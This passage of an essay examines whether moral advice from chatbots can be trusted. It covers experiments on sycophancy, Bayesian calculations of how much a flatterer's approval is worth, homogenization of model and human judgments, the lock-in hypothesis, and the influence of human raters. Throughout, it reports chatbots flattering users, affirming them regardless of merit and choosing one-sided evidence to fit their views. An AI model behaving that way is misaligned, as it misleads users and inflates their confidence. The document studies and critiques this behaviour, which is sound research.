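The effect may have been smaller in the live chat because people's memories of their own quarrels anchored their judgements. Even so, a rise of a full point, from roughly 4.2 (just above the midpoint of the scale) to roughly 5.2, is a lot for eight turns of conversation. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. When participants wrote to the other party in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

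The live chat doesn't show which group ended up further from the truth, because nobody knows who was in the right in the real conflicts. The endorsing chatbot may have reassured some people who deserved it, and the disapproving one may have made innocent people feel guilty. Even a neutral chatbot would have been an imperfect baseline, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

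*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on political issues such as gun control and abortion. As a baseline, a control group in the first experiment talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, a chatbot instructed to validate people's views made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04. The same model without those instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

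These changes are small, perhaps because people have already heard most of the arguments about gun control. The last of the three experiments tested the effects of validation and information separately. A validating chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than a disagreeing one only when both chatbots supplied facts. Validation by itself made the conversation more enjoyable, but the change in opinions came from the one-sided selection of facts.

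The strongest evidence against worrying about ordinary chatbots comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which 1,510 Americans said which way they leaned on ten of the 30 decisions and then made each decision, sometimes after a short chat with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after a chat than without one. This effect did not differ significantly between the moral decisions, such as sharing money with a stranger or redistributing a prize, and the others. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that chatting would move the two sides further apart.

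They suggest that the remaining 38% of considerations brought the two sides closer together, because people are more likely to have overlooked a point against their leaning than one in its favour. When they instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the supporting share rose to 77% and the two sides no longer moved closer together. The balance of arguments in a chat predicted its influence better than the flattery did, which agrees with Rathje and colleagues.

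However, people's certainty that they had chosen well rose by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations after the ordinary chats. It rose more after the more sycophantic chats, although these reduced errors less on the decisions that had a correct answer. The participants had also formed their leanings only moments before chatting, on problems in which nobody was accusing them of anything. The woman would like to be innocent, so she is more like the people who discussed their own conflicts. Nobody has yet compared such people with a group who did not use a chatbot.

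### How much an affirmation is worth

Suppose that before opening the chatbot she was 60% sure she had acted rightly, and the chatbot then told her that she had. How sure she should be now depends only on the ratio between how often the chatbot would say this to people who had acted rightly and how often it would say it to people who had acted wrongly.

A candid friend might affirm 80% of right acts and 30% of wrong ones. If 60 of 100 people in the woman's position acted rightly, the friend affirms 48 of them and 12 of the other 40, so 48 of the 60 people affirmed acted rightly. Someone who was 60% confident of having acted rightly should therefore become 80% confident after the friend's affirmation. In terms of odds, the affirmation multiplies 60 to 40, or 1.5, by 80/30 to give 4, which is a probability of 80%.

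A flatterer who affirms everybody affirms the 60 people who deserve it and the 40 who don't, so his affirmation should leave the woman's confidence at 60%. The same is true if he affirms only half of each group, because his approval is still equally likely whether or not someone deserves it. If she mistakes his affirmation for a candid friend's, her confidence will rise to 80%, which is 20 points more than the evidence supports.

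Real chatbots are presumably somewhere in between. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a model's sycophancy on a question by a rate λ, which is 0 if it always reports its own view and 1 if it always follows the user. Suppose that a chatbot would otherwise judge as well as the candid friend, but that half the time it simply approves (λ = 0.5). The results for the 100 people are then:

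| Adviser | Affirmed, of 60 who acted rightly | Affirmed, of 40 who acted wrongly | Share of affirmed people who acted rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid friend (λ = 0) | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Half flatterer (λ = 0.5) | 54 | 26 | 67.5% |
| Complete flatterer (λ = 1) | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The Reddit figures give a rough upper limit on how confident the woman should be after a model affirms her. If Reddit's verdicts are correct, the models affirmed 51% of people who had acted wrongly. At best, they would also affirm everyone who had acted rightly, and her confidence should then rise from 60% to about 75%. At worst, they would affirm only 51% of those people too, and her confidence should stay at 60%. The rate at which models affirm people who were in the right therefore matters as much as the widely reported 51%. The limit applies to her only if her case resembles the Reddit posts.

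### Evidence chosen to fit the user's view

In a longer conversation, a chatbot not only affirms a user's view but also supplies examples and considerations, which can mislead her even if all of them are true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a result about a learner who reasons perfectly but doesn't realize that the chatbot picks its evidence to suit her.

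The learner starts with some evidence *d*₀ and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She picks one hypothesis, *g*, with probability *p*(*g* | *d*₀), and tells the chatbot which one she picked. An honest chatbot ignores *g* and draws its next example, *d*₁, from the world. As honest examples accumulate, the learner comes to favour whichever hypothesis best predicts what happens, and if one of them is true, its probability approaches 1.

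A sycophantic chatbot instead draws *d*₁ from the examples one would expect if *g* were true. The learner takes *d*₁ for news about the world and applies Bayes' rule:

*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) / Σₖ *p*(*d*₁ | *k*) *p*(*k* | *d*₀)

The sum at the bottom runs over all the hypotheses *k*. To find out what happens on average, Batista and Griffiths weight each possible result by how often it occurs. The chance that a learner sees a particular example *d*₁ is the chance that she names some hypothesis multiplied by the chance that this hypothesis yields *d*₁, added up over all hypotheses:

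Σ_g *p*(*d*₁ | *g*) *p*(*g* | *d*₀)

This is the same sum as the denominator of Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. That leaves *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀). Summing this over every possible example gives *p*(*h* | *d*₀), because the probabilities of the examples under *h* total 1. On average, then, learners believe *h* exactly as strongly as before the conversation. The calculation doesn't involve the truth, because the evidence was chosen without reference to it.

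A learner who keeps naming *g* keeps receiving examples that fit *g*, and grows more and more certain of it. Suppose that 100 people each think it 60% likely that they acted rightly, and that 60 of them tell the chatbot they did while 40 say they did not. After a long enough conversation, the 60 are certain they acted rightly and the 40 are certain they did not, though none of them has learned anything about whether they did. Their average confidence that they acted rightly is still 60%.

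The assumption about how people settle on a hypothesis favours the chatbot. If 100 people each think it 60% likely that they were in the right, all of them will probably say they were. The chatbot would then give them evidence for that, and they would all end up certain of it. In that case average opinion does move towards whatever people were already inclined to believe about themselves.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. They stated a guess and their confidence in it, received another set of numbers from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, and repeated this until they had made three guesses. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers going up by two". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both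 that guess and the true rule, so it seems to confirm the guess but doesn't help people tell the two apart.

| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

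People who used the default chatbot grew slightly more confident, although 94% of them were wrong. Most of those who saw random numbers also failed, but they knew they had. About 16% of the random group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the measured gap in confidence may be somewhat inaccurate. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to make people feel intelligent but none about which numbers to show. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so praise evidently didn't make people do worse than they did with the default chatbot.

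Because a puzzle about numbers has a known answer, it can show a gap between confidence and accuracy, which is almost impossible to demonstrate for a quarrel. The experiment also shows that a widely used model with no special instructions has much the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's guess. But it can't show that chatbots mislead people about right and wrong. Participants had no stake in the answer, and the random numbers were real instances of the rule. For the woman's quarrel, a chatbot has no unbiased facts to offer, only her account and general considerations about friendship and secrets, and the experiment doesn't show how selectively it would present those. Conlon and Schwardmann's count of supporting and opposing considerations is better evidence on that point.

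### What the argument removes

These findings partly answer the four questions about whether an influence is off-track. The first is whether the influence changes the belief. Endorsement clearly does when compared with disapproval, at least for people judging their own conflicts. The evidence is mixed when the comparison is with no chat at all, because people became more certain but their choices moved away from their first leanings. The causal premise is therefore better supported for how sure the woman became than for which side she took.

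To the extent that the chatbot was following the user, it would have pushed the other way if the friend had been typing instead, and who is typing is morally irrelevant. There is good evidence that models favour whoever is asking, although Atwell and colleagues' results suggest that the user's opinion alone has a small effect in some commercial models.

Sycophantic chatbots persuade partly by giving reasons, since one-sided facts had more influence than validation. The woman may keep any true point the chatbot raised, but she should give up the impression that there was little to say on the other side, because her own leaning determined which points she heard.

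The Reddit posts provide a little independent evidence on whether a chatbot's approval goes with acting rightly, and it is discouraging. The posts are compatible both with approval being uninformative and with approval justifying a rise in confidence from 60% to 75%.

If the chatbot would have cleared her regardless and she learned nothing new from it, the argument debunks her entire gain in confidence, from 60% to 80%. It doesn't debunk the original 60%, which rested on her memory of the conversation with her colleague and her own sense of what friends owe each other, because the chatbot influenced neither. She should go back to being 60% sure, which leaves a 40% chance that she owes her friend an apology.

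One reply is that none of this matters because users know that chatbots flatter them, and they discount the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann mention this as a possible reason why sycophancy did so little harm in their experiment, and compare it to how buyers read advertisements. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' online discussions, describes some users who found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless because it would validate any position. A user who discounts flattery completely gains no confidence from it, so there is nothing to debunk.

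Most of the evidence suggests that people don't discount sycophancy nearly enough. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the endorsing chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and trusted it more than the disapproving one. Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more certain when the chatbot was more sycophantic, which is the opposite of what full discounting would produce. Good reasoning doesn't fully protect people either. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which even an ideally rational user can grow more and more confident in a false belief. Partial discounting leaves part of the problem. If the woman treats a complete flatterer as a half flatterer, she will go to 67.5% when she should have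 stayed at 60%.

A person can also discount a flatterer's judgment too much. The half flatterer approves when it shouldn't, but it never disapproves to flatter. Of the 100 people, it tells 20 that they were wrong, and 6 of them (30%) had acted rightly. The candid friend tells 40 that they were wrong, and 12 of them (also 30%) had acted rightly. So if the chatbot had told the woman that she had let her friend down, she should have taken it as seriously as if a candid friend had said so.

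## Homogenization

One way to check a flatterer's verdict is to ask other people. Suppose the woman told her story to eleven friends, and they all said she had done nothing wrong. Their agreement would be reassuring, but much less so if each friend had asked the same chatbot and passed on its answer.

Homogenization can mean that different models give similar answers, that people who write with models produce similar text, or that people come to hold similar moral beliefs. Any of these can happen without the others. Researchers have good evidence that writing is converging. The evidence about models is disputed, and very little research concerns moral belief.

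### How similar the models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. To compare two answers, they had a program turn each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2 for similarity, and identical answers would score 1. Answers from two different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social-media page about success.

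Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are a poor standard of comparison. Any two answers to one question share a subject and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. So they compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in reply to the same request, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The typical pair still scored about 0.7. Part of the original finding holds, because the answers in Jiang and colleagues' study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did.

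Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers than language models. Of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, about 90% compared it to a river, but that is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. They tried to collect human answers online but didn't use the responses because they suspected language models had written most of them.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) compared people's and models' verdicts on 500 short cases, such as whether an excuse for neglecting a duty was reasonable. On average, two people gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time, and two leading models did so 91.2% of the time. The models' reasons were much more alike than the people's. When people and models chose from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and gratitude, to explain why an action was wrong, the overlap between two models'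 choices averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for two people.

These results suggest that a second chatbot's verdict is not a fully separate opinion. The three leading models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each disagreed with the human majority in about 11% of cases. If those disagreements had been unrelated, two models would have agreed with each other about 80% of the time. They agreed 91% of the time, which means that both disagreed with the majority in about 7% of cases. So when one model disagreed with the majority, there was a roughly 60% chance that the other did too. Some of this overlap would occur anyway, since a difficult case can mislead any two judges, and the majority verdict, which came from only three people, may sometimes have been wrong.

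Models agree less on contested questions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios. The other 21 were mostly cases that philosophers dispute, such as versions of the footbridge case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 agreed only weakly with every other model in the study (a kappa of 0.32 to 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On contested questions, users of the same chatbot are therefore more likely to converge than users of different chatbots. This requires the chatbot to give consistent answers, which ChatGPT did not do when researchers asked it about the trolley problem in 2022.

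### How people's writing converges

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured how much the complexity of writing varied from one text to another in about 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts, the earliest from 2018. In all three collections this variation declined after the release of ChatGPT, although it had already been falling in the abstracts. Among the stories and abstracts, a rise in machine-written text also predicted later declines in variation. To test the cause directly, the researchers had three models polish human-written texts. This reduced the variation by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the type of text, while most of the rewritten texts stayed very close to the originals in meaning.

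Writing suggestions can also change the content. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short pieces in English on topics such as their favourite food and festival. Some participants received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and these often mentioned pizza, sushi or Christmas. The Indians who received suggestions took about half their submitted text from the model, and they wrote more like the Americans than Indians without suggestions did. In an illustration from the paper, a user means to name the Indian film star Shah Rukh Khan as his favourite celebrity but accepts the suggestion of Sylvester Stallone. This makes his essay more American, but may not have changed his taste in actors.

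Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, come closer to studying opinions. They had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. Neutral essays were 69% more common among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users also reported that their essays were not in their own voice. However, they had chosen to rely on the chatbot, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let a model write for them. The questionnaires covered attitudes to AI, creativity and writing preferences, so the study can't show whether anybody's view of money changed.

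Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars. The revisions moved the essays in a common direction, towards supporting the cars, and sometimes changed a conclusion even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. This is compatible with Sourati and colleagues' finding that meaning stays much the same, because essays for and against self-driving cars discuss the same things and can get a high similarity score despite their opposite conclusions.

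### Whether moral beliefs are converging

None of these studies measured whether people's moral beliefs had become more alike. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research on language, perspectives and reasoning, and acknowledge that the field lacks long-term studies of how relying on models affects thinking. They describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with a model changed people's answers to a later survey, but the subject was social media and the researchers had deliberately slanted the model. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* discusses the risk that training models on human feedback homogenizes people's values, but does not report a measured effect.

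The experiments on moral advice are more relevant. Lyu and colleagues' chatbot moved people towards whichever moral theory it followed, so a population that consulted one such chatbot would probably move in one direction. But a group's average can shift without its members' views becoming more alike. Teng and colleagues made people's ratings less extreme, but only with a chatbot they had instructed to do so.

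The best evidence about an ordinary chatbot is Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that chats brought opposed choices, including moral ones, modestly closer together. But participants chose immediately after chatting, so the experiment doesn't show that their moral beliefs converged in any lasting way.

Sycophancy can work against convergence, because a model that agrees with each party to a quarrel drives the two further apart. Users are more likely to converge when they ask a general question, such as whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages, without revealing which answer they would like.

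### Agreement as evidence

Convergence is not a fault in itself. Most people now believe that slavery is wrong, and their agreement is no reason to doubt it. An adviser who led everyone to a true belief would also make their beliefs more alike.

When people's moral intuitions come from a shared source, their agreement is weaker evidence that those intuitions are right. Kahane discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that if we would all have some attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it justified. In Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment, most people sided with ChatGPT's advice, so a poll would have found a majority for or against pushing the stranger depending on which advice the researchers had given them.

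The argument fits Kahane's schema with one change. The causal premise is that a shared source explains why people agree on a verdict, and the epistemic premise is that the source would have made them agree on it whether or not the verdict was true. The conclusion concerns the support that each person's belief gets from the others' agreement, so her belief may still be justified if she has reasons of her own. This matters for Sinnott-Armstrong's demand that people find inferential confirmation for their intuitions, because the easiest confirmation to find is that other people share them, and a common source can undermine that confirmation.

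A simple calculation shows how much can be lost. Suppose that each of the woman's eleven friends has a 60% chance of judging her quarrel correctly, and that before hearing them she thinks either verdict equally likely. If they judge independently, the chance that most of them are right is the chance that at least six are:

Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75

Here C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* friends out of eleven. The majority does better than any one friend because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out. If all eleven copy a chatbot that is right 60% of the time, they all give the same answer, so the majority is also right 60% of the time.

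People may copy the chatbot only some of the time. Suppose each friend is as likely to adopt the chatbot's verdict as to form her own. When the chatbot is right, each friend is right 80% of the time and the majority is nearly always right. When it is wrong, each friend is right only 30% of the time and the majority is right about 8% of the time. Overall, the majority is right about 62% of the time.

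| How the friends judge | Each friend is right | The majority is right | A unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 75% | 99% |
| Copying the chatbot half the time | 60% | 62% | 87% |
| Always copying the chatbot | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Copying half the time therefore removes most of the majority's advantage, even though each friend is as reliable as before. The last column matters most to the woman, since all eleven friends cleared her. If she believes they judged independently when in fact they all copied, she will be 99% sure of their verdict when she should be only 60% sure.

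A better chatbot would change what the friends believe, but their agreement would still add no evidence. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, friends who always copied it would be more reliable than the majority view of eleven independent friends. But after hearing from one of the friends who copied the chatbot, the woman would learn nothing new from the other ten.

Dependence also limits what can be learned from averaging, for instance when a survey asks people to rate how wrong an act is. Suppose that each of *n* people's ratings contains an error of the same typical size, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

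*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With a thousand people and a correlation of only 0.1, this is 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten. Adding more people hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here. Errors that everybody shares remain in the average however many people contribute.

The ρ in this formula is the correlation between people's errors. Their answers may be similar simply because they are all correct, so the similarity scores from Jiang and colleagues cannot substitute for ρ. To estimate ρ for moral judgements, researchers would need an independent way to tell when people are mistaken, which nobody has for contested questions.

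### The lock-in hypothesis

Agreement could become even less informative if models learn from people whom earlier models have influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually leave a population with false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each of them regularly receives new but imperfect evidence. The AI gathers everyone's current opinions and reports a combined estimate, which each person then treats as fresh information. But that estimate already contains her earlier opinion, so she counts it twice. The AI then collects her now more confident opinion and passes it on to everyone again.

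The result depends on how much weight the AI gives each person's opinion, λ₁, and how much weight each person gives the AI's, λ₂. Each trip round the loop multiplies a unit of confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate. Chance patterns in the early evidence then outweigh everything that comes later, and the group never settles on the truth. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually settles on the truth. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 each are enough for lock-in.

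Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but that depends on how the AI combines opinions. If it averaged them, each person's weight, λ₁, would be 1/(*N* − 1), which shrinks as the number of people grows. Lock-in would then require λ₂ to be above 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. They would also have to keep overlooking the double counting.

A simulation with 100 artificial agents followed the predicted pattern. The agents held opinions on four disputed topics from a Reddit forum and repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them. On every topic, they converged near one end of the range of opinion. This shows that the loop can occur among language models told to trust an authority, but people may be harder to persuade.

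The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues examined about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, and measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety declined over time among users of GPT-4 but increased among users of GPT-3.5. For both models, the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version. When the researchers followed individual heavy users and controlled for other influences, the main measure of variety again fell after new versions, but the result was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .07).

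Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why variety fell at those moments. A new version might, for example, attract different tasks. The measure also records only which subjects people brought up, so two users who both ask about abortion look similar even if they hold opposite views. The hypothesis therefore describes a way moral opinion could become fixed, but there is no good evidence yet that this has begun.

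### Good arguments or a shared source

Defenders of chatbots can reply that people also come to agree when they hear the same good arguments. If a chatbot pointed out to thousands of people that a secret belongs to the person who confided it, and they found this convincing, their agreement would be a sign of moral progress. Conlon and Schwardmann's results give this reply some support, because the views of the people in their experiment seem to have converged as they heard considerations they had overlooked.

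This reply defends the beliefs better than it defends treating agreement as evidence for them. When eleven people accept the same argument, there is still only one argument for the conclusion. Their acceptance adds support if each of them has looked for flaws, just as a proof becomes more trustworthy when several mathematicians check it. But Landes and colleagues found signs that people accept any advice that seems good enough, which would make them poor at finding flaws.

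Experiments could test whether people's moral views converge because of good arguments or because of a shared source by supplying one without the other. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, has a suitable design. In one condition the model tries to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, and in another it informs them without trying to persuade. A moral version could give some people a verdict with no reasons and others the main considerations on both sides with no verdict. If only the second group converged, the arguments would be the better explanation. The trolley study in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* included the verdict-only half of this test, and verdicts without arguments shifted people's judgments as much as verdicts with arguments did.

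Reasons without a verdict can still mislead if somebody has chosen them to favour one side, so a second test is necessary. Researchers could give two groups chatbots with opposed moral outlooks, as Lyu and colleagues did, and later have each group discuss the same cases with the other group's chatbot. If good arguments caused the agreement, the two groups should end up with similar views whichever chatbot they started with. If the source caused it, each group would keep its first chatbot's view or adopt the second's. Lyu and colleagues' participants never heard from the other chatbot, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

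The woman can investigate on a smaller scale by asking her friends how they reached their verdict. One person who talked to both women and never consulted a chatbot gives her more new evidence than ten friends who repeat a chatbot's answer.

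## The demographics of the people who rate model answers

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so friends who repeat a chatbot's verdict may be passing on the raters' moral views. Different raters might have produced a chatbot that told the woman to apologize. A debunker could then argue that she thinks she's innocent only because of who the raters were.

That is true only if the raters come disproportionately from certain groups, those groups rate answers differently, the differences change the trained model, and the model changes what its users believe.

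### Who the raters are

The most detailed figures are from 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what five companies had published about training their models. OpenAI used 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About half came from South or South-East Asia, and 17% came from the United States. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many were from the Philippines and Bangladesh. Three-quarters of the contractors were under 35, and 90% had been to university. The raters for the forerunner of Anthropic's Claude all lived in the United States, and 68% were White.

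In the documents Chalkidis examined, neither company gave such figures for its later models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025. Anthropic states only that it finds raters through several outside platforms. Current chatbots' raters may therefore be quite different from those of 2022.

Academic researchers often leave out similar details. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 tasks in which people rated or labelled text for published papers. The papers usually reported how these people were recruited (90% of tasks), but seldom whether they were trained (19%) or how well they knew the language (24%). Many also omitted the raters' and labellers' pay and social background.

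Even complete demographic figures could mislead, because companies also select raters in other ways. OpenAI chose its contractors partly for how closely their ratings agreed with its own researchers' ratings. A young graduate in Manila and an older one in Ohio who both passed that test might rate answers similarly. Anthropic did not select for agreement and mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so their backgrounds could affect their ratings more.

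### Whether different raters produce a different model

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of Americans, and found that OpenAI's models moved towards the views of liberal and well-educated people after training on human feedback. They could not tell whether the raters caused this shift, because the same training also introduced the company's guidelines. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links people's ratings to their backgrounds. Researchers can use it to compare groups of raters, but they cannot tell from a difference in ratings how much a model would change if developers trained it on one group's ratings instead of another's.

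Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested this directly. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts about gender for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained separate copies of seven fairly small models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Only the source of the ratings differed, so the comparison isolates the raters' influence, much as Greene's trapdoor isolated personal force. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

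| Groups compared | Difference in their ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men rated answers 18% less toxic | The women's models were about 3.5 points less toxic |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated answers 27% more emotionally aware | The liberals' models were about 5 points more emotionally aware |
| White and Black participants | Black participants rated answers 44% more emotionally aware | The White participants' models were about 5 points more emotionally aware |

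The percentages in the middle column probably describe odds, because they come from a regression on ordered ratings. If so, when a woman has a 50% chance of rating an answer above a given toxicity level, a man has about a 45% chance. A person's group is therefore a poor guide to how they will rate an answer. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

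The experiment is good evidence that raters' backgrounds can affect a model, but the effects were small and narrow. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues measured how the models expressed themselves, not whom they would blame for a quarrel. A higher score from GPT-4o-mini shows that a model moved closer to GPT-4o-mini's standards, which may resemble those of some groups more than others.

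### Other influences, and the effect on users

In a commercial chatbot, the raters' influence is much harder to separate from everything else that shaped the model, partly because raters work from written guidelines. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, and its researchers acknowledged that their own preferences had shaped the model, so the contractors were partly applying other people's values.

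Models can also provide the feedback. Anthropic bases this feedback on written principles, partly to replace the values implicit in raters' choices. This gives more influence to whoever writes the principles. Raters may still have some influence, since the judging model could have learned from earlier ratings.

According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), models already partly match the opinions in their training text before any training on ratings. Chalkidis adds that Anthropic used votes from websites including Reddit for the first stage of training the system that scored its early model's answers. A chatbot that values loyalty over candour may have learned this from contractors, a company's rules, advice columns or anonymous voters, and evidence against one of these sources is not evidence against the others.

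It is also unclear how much the raters influence users. Lyu and colleagues changed people's moral judgements with chatbots, but they had instructed those chatbots to follow opposing moral theories. Ali and colleagues produced much smaller differences between models and did not test how these affected users. Neither study traced influence from raters through a model to users, and a small difference in a model's tone may not affect anyone's moral beliefs.

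Raters' influence can shrink before it reaches users, as a rough calculation shows. If replacing the raters would reverse a chatbot's verdict on 5% of moral questions, and 38% of users' verdicts depend on its advice, as in the first footbridge experiment, then replacing the raters would reverse about 2% of users' verdicts. The 5% is invented, and the true figure could be much higher on questions that divide social groups. But if the overall effect is close to 2%, learning about the raters should barely change how confident a user is in a typical belief. The errors would still matter for society, because millions of people might share them.

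### "Only because of where you grew up"

The complaint about raters has the same form as a familiar complaint about upbringing, such as "You're only a liberal because your parents were." Philosophers call such causes irrelevant influences. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) defines one as something that influenced a person's belief but has no bearing on whether it is true.

Her main example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

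Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. Going to Oxford gave Cohen no comparable reason for his belief. But White thinks that if anything should worry Cohen, it is that other intelligent people disagree with him. Vavova replies that a dictator might brainwash everybody into the same opinion. Nobody would then disagree, yet people who discovered the brainwashing would still have reason to doubt what they believed.

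Elga (2008) argues in *Lucky to be rational* that an irrelevant influence should lower your confidence only if it may have made you break your own standards of reasoning. Lack of oxygen at high altitude can impair a pilot's thinking while she still feels perfectly confident. If she learns that she is flying that high, she should doubt her fuel calculation, even if it is right. Cohen should likewise become less confident if Oxford led him to accept arguments from its own professors that he would have found weak elsewhere.

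But suppose Oxford gave Cohen different standards and he applied them perfectly. Elga thinks he could then keep his belief and consider himself lucky to have gone there. If it were never reasonable to do this, nobody could reasonably accept that chance had shaped their whole way of judging, even with overwhelming evidence.

This doesn't help someone who has merely taken a chatbot's word. Elga distinguishes a person's considered judgements from the way things look to her. She can correct for the way things look, as drivers do with a mirror that makes other cars seem further away. The woman can likewise treat the chatbot's verdict as one more piece of evidence that might mislead her. She would be in Cohen's position only if years of such advice had changed how she judges quarrels in general.

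Vavova is less willing than Elga to let people conclude that they were lucky. In her central case, you read some data on pet therapy as part of an experiment and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that they showed half of the participants hidden images that made them misread the data. You may not have been in that half, but you now have good reason to be less confident. You can't dismiss the worry by insisting that pet therapy does work.

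In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova concludes from such cases that you should lower your confidence to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't depend on the belief itself or on your arguments for it. She describes this principle as treating beliefs as innocent until proven guilty. She rejects the stricter principle that you should lower your confidence whenever you have no independent reason to think you are right. That would lead to a very general scepticism, because nobody can check whether the senses as a whole are reliable without using them.

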